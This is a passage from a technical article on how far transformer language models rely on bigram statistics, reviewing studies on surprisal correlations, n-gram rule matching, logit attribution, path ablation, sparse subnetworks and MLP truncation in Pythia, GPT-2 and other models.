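|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.737 | 54% |
| Pythia 160M | 0.690 | 48% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.650 | 42% |
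| Pythia 1B | 0.632 | 40% |
| GPT-2 small, retrained | 0.680 | 46% |
| GPT-2 small | 0.624 | 39% |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.582 | 34% |
| GPT-2 large | 0.583 | 34% |

These values are for fully trained models. Their output approached the bigram distribution early in training and then moved away from it, as *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) describes.

The share of variance that bigram surprisal explains also depends on how much a model adjusts its predictions using context. Pythia 1B's 40% therefore doesn't mean that bigram computation causes 40% of its output. Suppose a model's surprisal for each token is the bigram surprisal plus a correction from context, and the two vary independently. If each has a variance of 4, bigram surprisal explains 50% of the variance in the model's surprisal. If a better model's corrections have a variance of 12, the share falls to 25%, although the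 bigram part contributes the same amount as before. Real corrections aren't independent of the bigram surprisal, but the same problem remains.

The share can also be high without any bigram computation. A model that looked up only five-word sequences would still correlate with a bigram model, because a word that is likely after the last five words is usually fairly likely after the last one. Michaelov and colleagues cite earlier work that found a correlation of −0.61 between GPT-3's surprisals and a measure of how similar a word's meaning is to its context. That is 37% of the variance, more than bigrams share with GPT-2 large. But such similarity scores also correlate with word frequency, at 0.67 to 0.69 in Michaelov and colleagues' own data, so these percentages can't be added up as if each belonged to a separate mechanism.

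### Matching the model's top choice

In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) compared whole distributions instead of surprisals. He trained a 160-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and a 1.4-billion-parameter one on Wikipedia. He built prediction rules from counts in the training text. For each of the last few tokens, a rule either requires that exact token, accepts any token in its place or leaves the position out. These options give 378 rules for contexts of up to seven tokens.

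At each position, Nguyen picked the best rule, the one whose distribution was closest to the model's, and checked whether both had the same top token. In one story, after "Roxy loved to", the model and the best rule both predicted "play", but the story continued with "climb". The rule was based on counts of what follows a full stop, then any one word, then "loved to". The table compares the best rule with a fixed procedure that uses the longest recent sequence found in the training text.

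| Tokens of context | TinyStories, best rule | TinyStories, fixed procedure | Wikipedia, best rule | Wikipedia, fixed procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 24.3% | 24.3% |
| 2 | 44.8% | 42.5% | 39.2% | 36.8% |
| 3 | 54.3% | 48.7% | 48.8% | 42.9% |
| 5 | 68.8% | 54.6% | 58.5% | 43.7% |
| 7 | 78.0% | 56.7% | 65.0% | 43.9% |

A slightly different measure of closeness raises the two best results to 79% and 68%, the figures in Nguyen's abstract. Both figures depend on choosing the rule after seeing the model's answer. If the set contained one rule for every token in the vocabulary, each always predicting that token, the match would be 100% for any model and therefore uninformative. Nguyen points this out, and says his rules describe the model's predictions rather than explain them.

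The figures for one token of context need no such hindsight, since the fixed procedure there is the bigram table. The model and the table have the same favourite next token in 30% of cases on TinyStories and 24% on Wikipedia. Nguyen's distance between two distributions $p$ and $q$ also takes the rest of the vocabulary into account:

$$d(p, q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_b |p(b) - q(b)|$$

One minus this distance is the probability that the two distributions share. For example, the bigram table gives "York", "Zealand" and "ideas" probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. If the model gives them 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 in an article about sheep farming, the distance is 0.65 and the overlap is 35%. The average overlap between Nguyen's models and the bigram table was 26% on TinyStories and 23% on Wikipedia. When he trained models of three sizes on each dataset, the larger models were further from the table, which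 is consistent with the lower correlations in the larger Pythia models.

### How much loss a bigram table removes

Bigrams can be very useful for prediction even though a good model's output looks little like them. To measure this, one can compare the bigram table's loss with that of a uniform guess and that of the complete model:

$$\text{share} = \frac{L_{\text{uniform}} - L_{\text{bigram}}}{L_{\text{uniform}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

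The losses of the model, the bigram table and the uniform guess must all be measured on the same text with the same tokenizer. Nguyen's models have a loss of about 1.11 nats on TinyStories and 2.26 on Wikipedia, compared with 10.39 for a uniform guess over his 32,678 tokens, so they improve on the guess by about 9.28 and 8.13 nats. Calculating how much of that improvement bigrams explain would also require the bigram table's loss on the same stories and articles, which can't be calculated from the distances above.

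Barkeshli and his co-authors estimate an entropy of 5.40 for bigram text and 3.18 for natural language text. A uniform guess over GPT-2's vocabulary has an entropy of 10.82 nats. If the estimates are also in nats, the bigram model removes roughly 5.42 of a possible 7.64 nats, or 71%.

The true share could be lower or higher than this figure. A bigram table would do worse on new natural text than on its own samples, because new text contains pairs for which it has unreliable counts or none, and this would lower the share. But 3.18 is an extrapolated limit. With a real model that has a higher loss, the total improvement would be smaller, so the bigram table's share of it would be larger.

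The choice of baseline matters more than either of these errors. A uniform guess gives rare word fragments the same probability as "the", so almost any statistic of English improves on it greatly. If the baseline were instead a table of word frequencies that scored 7.5 nats on this text (a made-up but plausible value), bigrams would account for only 49% of the improvement. The percentage also depends on the unit. In perplexity, the exponential of the loss, the uniform guess scores 50,257, the bigram model about 221 and the limit about 24. The bigram model then removes 99.6% of the perplexity, although its perplexity is still nine times the limit.

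*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracks a related quantity, the bigram score, which is the cross-entropy that the mask search minimises, computed for the complete model. In the sheep-farming example, the model's bigram score is 2.27 nats, well above the minimum of 0.94, yet its surprisal is only 0.11 nats if the next word is "Zealand". A model can therefore make an excellent prediction with a poor bigram score, so the score does not measure how much bigrams reduce the loss.

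### Dividing a score among the layers

Finding out what current-token paths cause requires looking inside the model. One common method is direct logit attribution. The final residual stream is the sum of the token's embedding $e$ and the outputs of all attention parts $a_\ell$ and MLP parts $m_\ell$, so one can divide the score of a next token $b$ in the same way:

$$\text{logit}_b = \frac{1}{s}\Big(u_b \cdot e + \sum_\ell u_b \cdot a_\ell + \sum_\ell u_b \cdot m_\ell\Big)$$

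As in the formula for a single neuron, $u_b$ is the unembedding vector and $s$ is the scale of the final layer normalisation. The formula omits constants. Elhage and colleagues used this kind of calculation to show which tokens are promoted by an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

The parts' contributions add up exactly, but they don't show how much of the result each part causes. Suppose "York" leads "ideas" by 3.0, to which the direct path contributes 0.2, the first MLP layer 1.2, later MLP layers −0.9 and attention 2.5. The direct path and the first MLP layer appear to account for 47% of the lead. But if the later MLP layers mainly cancel the first one's output, the direct path and all the MLP layers together contribute only 0.5, or 17%. With stronger cancellation, an early layer's share could exceed 100%.

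Such cancellation is plausible in real models. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of deletion in MLP neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, and in attention heads that attend mostly to the current token and have large negative eigenvalues. Both might erase information only in certain contexts.

Layer normalisation adds another difficulty because the formula uses the value of $s$ from the complete run, but removing a part changes $s$. Suppose the stream is the sum of two perpendicular vectors of lengths 3 and 4, so its total length is 5. Without the second vector the length is 3, so normalisation makes the first vector's contribution 5/3 as large as before. The first vector's attribution in the original run doesn't include this change.

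Direct attribution also leaves out what later layers do with an early output, such as using the first MLP layer's output to recognise "New". Ablation captures these indirect effects but can exaggerate them, as when removing a bigram subnetwork makes a model produce only line breaks. It can also understate them if another part of the model compensates. Chang and Bergen note that a redundant weight may affect a behaviour only after the main circuit for it is removed. Single ablations can therefore mislead, as with the three edges in GPT-2 that each seemed dispensable until a second one was missing.

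To isolate the first MLP layer's direct effect on the loss, one could run the complete model normally and subtract that layer's output only at the end, just before the final normalisation. Later layers could then not compensate for the missing output or break down without it. Replacing the output with its average over many tokens would be fairer than subtracting all of it. Because Pythia's first MLP layer depends only on the current token, any increase in loss would then come from losing information about that token. The measurement would still exclude the layer's indirect effects through later layers.

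### Adding longer paths step by step

Elhage and colleagues measured the effect of whole groups of paths in a two-layer model without MLP layers. They grouped the paths by the number of attention heads through which information passes on its way to the output. If the attention patterns stay fixed, each layer is a linear map. With $H_1$ and $H_2$ for the two layers' maps, the final stream is

$$e + H_1 e + H_2 e + H_2 H_1 e$$

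The first term is the direct path, the next two go through a single head, and the last goes through a head in each layer. The procedure needs four runs on the same text:

1. Run the model normally and save its attention patterns.
2. Run it with those patterns, save each head's output, but add nothing to the stream. The prediction now comes from the direct path alone.
3. Run it again with the same patterns and add the outputs saved in step 2, while saving the new ones. This brings in the paths through one head.
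4. Run it once more and add the outputs saved in step 3, which brings in the paths through two heads.

The drop in loss from one run to the next is the marginal effect of the paths that the later run adds. Among paths through a single head, those through second-layer heads mattered most. Paths through two heads made little difference, so Elhage and colleagues concluded that an account of this model should focus on the direct path and single heads. They caution that paths through several heads may be much more important in larger models. The test covers only the information that heads move. It keeps the attention patterns fixed, so a first-layer head can still influence where a second-layer head attends in every run.

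These marginal effects depend on the order in which the paths are added. If there are only two possible next tokens and two paths each raise the correct one's score by 2, the first path lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.13 nats and the second lowers it from 0.13 to 0.02. The first path gets about five times the credit even though both change the score by the same amount. Starting with the direct path therefore favours bigram information over anything a later group of paths could have supplied equally well.

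The procedure does not apply directly to a deep model with MLP layers, because the contributions of different paths do not simply add up. Chang and Bergen's test of the embeddings with all layers removed corresponds to the second run, but they scored it by correlation rather than loss. The test also leaves out the current-token paths through MLP layers, which probably carry much of the bigram information.

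Limiting the context comes closer to an equivalent for deep models. If a model receives only the current token, its prediction includes the effect of every path from that token, through any number of MLP layers. Giving it the last two tokens, then three and so on, shows how much each additional token lowers the loss. Nguyen plotted these losses for a 1.4-billion-parameter model on TinyStories, with contexts of one to seven tokens. He used them to detect overfitting, since the losses for two to seven tokens eventually rose even on the training stories, while the full-context loss on those stories kept falling.

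A single token is an unusual input, however, because during normal training a token is the whole context only at the first position of a sequence. In a separate test, Nguyen gave the smaller TinyStories model each of about 22,800 tokens alone and compared its predictions with the bigram table. The predictions were closer for common tokens than for rare ones. A second transformer, trained so that each token could attend only to itself, came much closer to the table. Nguyen attributes the difference between the two models to the surrounding context, which "dilutes" the first model's learning of bigrams. So the loss from a single token may understate how much the same paths contribute when the model is given a whole text.

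### Why very sparse subnetworks turn into bigram models

Chang and Bergen found that the surprisals of very sparse optimal subnetworks correlated more with those of a bigram model than with those of the full model the subnetworks were meant to copy. In Pythia 160M, the correlation with the bigram model fell slightly at the highest sparsity but stayed well above the correlation with the full model.

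This follows almost directly from the target if the subnetwork has too few weights to make good use of context. Suppose it can use only the current token $a$. The distribution $q$ that best matches the full model's predictions $p(b \mid x)$ over all texts $x$ that end in $a$ is their average:

$$q(b \mid a) = \text{average of } p(b \mid x) \text{ over texts } x \text{ ending in } a$$

If the full model gives "York" a probability of 0.9 in half of the texts that end in "New" and 0.3 in the other half, the best single prediction for all of them is the average, 0.6. When the full model's predictions are right on average, these averages are the bigram probabilities. Using very few weights to copy the full model therefore leads to bigram predictions, whether or not the full model contains a bigram mechanism.

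Chang and Bergen conclude that bigram predictions are an efficient way to lower the loss when a network has few weights available. This result does not measure the share of the full model's output that bigram computation causes, because the remaining weights may replace the early prediction as well as refine it.

### When pair associations compete with context

Bigram information can also interfere with a prediction that depends on context. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) studies this conflict. It uses the term "distributional association" for a prediction that depends only on the last token, such as "the" after "to", and "in-context reasoning" for one that combines several tokens, such as "Mary" at the end of the Mary-and-John sentence.

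The researchers began with a small artificial task. Each sequence has 256 characters, which mostly follow the bigram statistics of Shakespeare's text. One character is a trigger. Half of the time, a fixed noise token follows it, and otherwise the next character is a target that the researchers choose at random for each sequence. The sequence ends with the trigger, and the model must predict what comes next. It can learn that the noise token follows the trigger as an ordinary bigram, but it has to find the target in the context.

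A two-layer transformer learned to predict the noise token with a probability of about 0.5, as the training data required. When Chen, Bruna and Bietti removed its second MLP layer, the probability of the target rose to about 0.98. The second layer's attention had learned to attend to targets after earlier triggers and to ignore noise tokens. Removing the first MLP layer instead made the model predict noise with high probability, so in this model the association between trigger and noise was in the second MLP layer, not the first.

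They explain this division of labour with a simpler model that has one attention layer and one linear feed-forward layer. At the start of training, the feed-forward layer sees the trigger by itself, while attention averages over the whole sequence. If both use a learning rate of $\eta$, $\alpha$ is the probability of noise and $N$ is the number of ordinary characters, the first training step raises the noise token's lead by about

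$$\eta\,\alpha \quad \text{through the feed-forward layer and} \quad \frac{\eta\,\alpha}{N} \quad \text{through attention}$$

With a probability of 0.5 and 65 characters, the feed-forward effect is 65 times as large. Attention also needs many more examples before this weak signal stands out from random variation. The result describes only the earliest steps of a highly simplified model, but it gives a reason for MLP layers to learn bigrams first.

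Chen, Bruna and Bietti then looked for the same conflict in Pythia 1B. They used a method called LASER, which Sharma and co-authors had introduced in 2023. It splits a weight matrix into simple pieces, ordered by size, and keeps only the largest. In the input matrix of the last MLP layer, they kept 1.25% of the pieces, or about 25 of 2,048. The next-word probabilities after "Madrid is located in" changed as follows:

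| Next word | Complete model | After truncation |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.499 | 0.027 |
| Spain | 0.079 | 0.300 |
| a | 0.069 | 0.002 |
| southern | 0.023 | 0.044 |
| northern | 0.021 | 0.046 |

The score of "the" fell by 4.25 relative to that of "Spain". This is an effect of the working model's weights on its output, not a correlation. At training step 14,000, truncating an MLP matrix in the eleventh of the model's 16 layers raised the ratio of the correct name's probability to that of "the" from 2.3 to 12.3 on 100 Mary-and-John sentences.

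It is less clear that the truncated weights contain bigrams. By the last layer, the stream at "in" also carries information about "Madrid" and "located", so the MLP may promote "the" because of the whole phrase. The researchers acknowledge that an association could depend on this extra information and that they restrict it to the last token mainly for convenience. Measuring the truncated part's effect on "the" after "in" across many unrelated texts would help, because a true bigram effect should be nearly the same in all of them. The late layers are also far from the first MLP layer, where bigram subnetworks are most concentrated, though a model could easily store such associations in both places.

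The word "the" isn't a mistake here either, since the complete model continues "Madrid is located in the north of Spain", which is grammatical and only slightly inaccurate. Chen, Bruna and Bietti also searched for the layer and degree of truncation that worked best on each Pythia task, so the large effects show what a well-chosen truncation can do rather than what a typical MLP layer does.

The results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are mixed. With one worked example in the prompt, removing most of a late MLP layer by truncation raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3 from 56.0% to 66.1%, and with two examples from 72.2% to 74.4%. Two versions of Llama-3.1-8B gained 0.7 to 1.4 points under the same conditions. With four or eight examples, all three models did worse after truncation, by 0.4 to 2.7 points. These losses suggest that the layer doesn't mainly supply misleading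 associations. Such associations may matter less once the context is clear enough, so that truncation mostly removes useful information. But a simpler explanation could also account for these accuracies, such as a change in how the model formats its answers when it has seen only one example.
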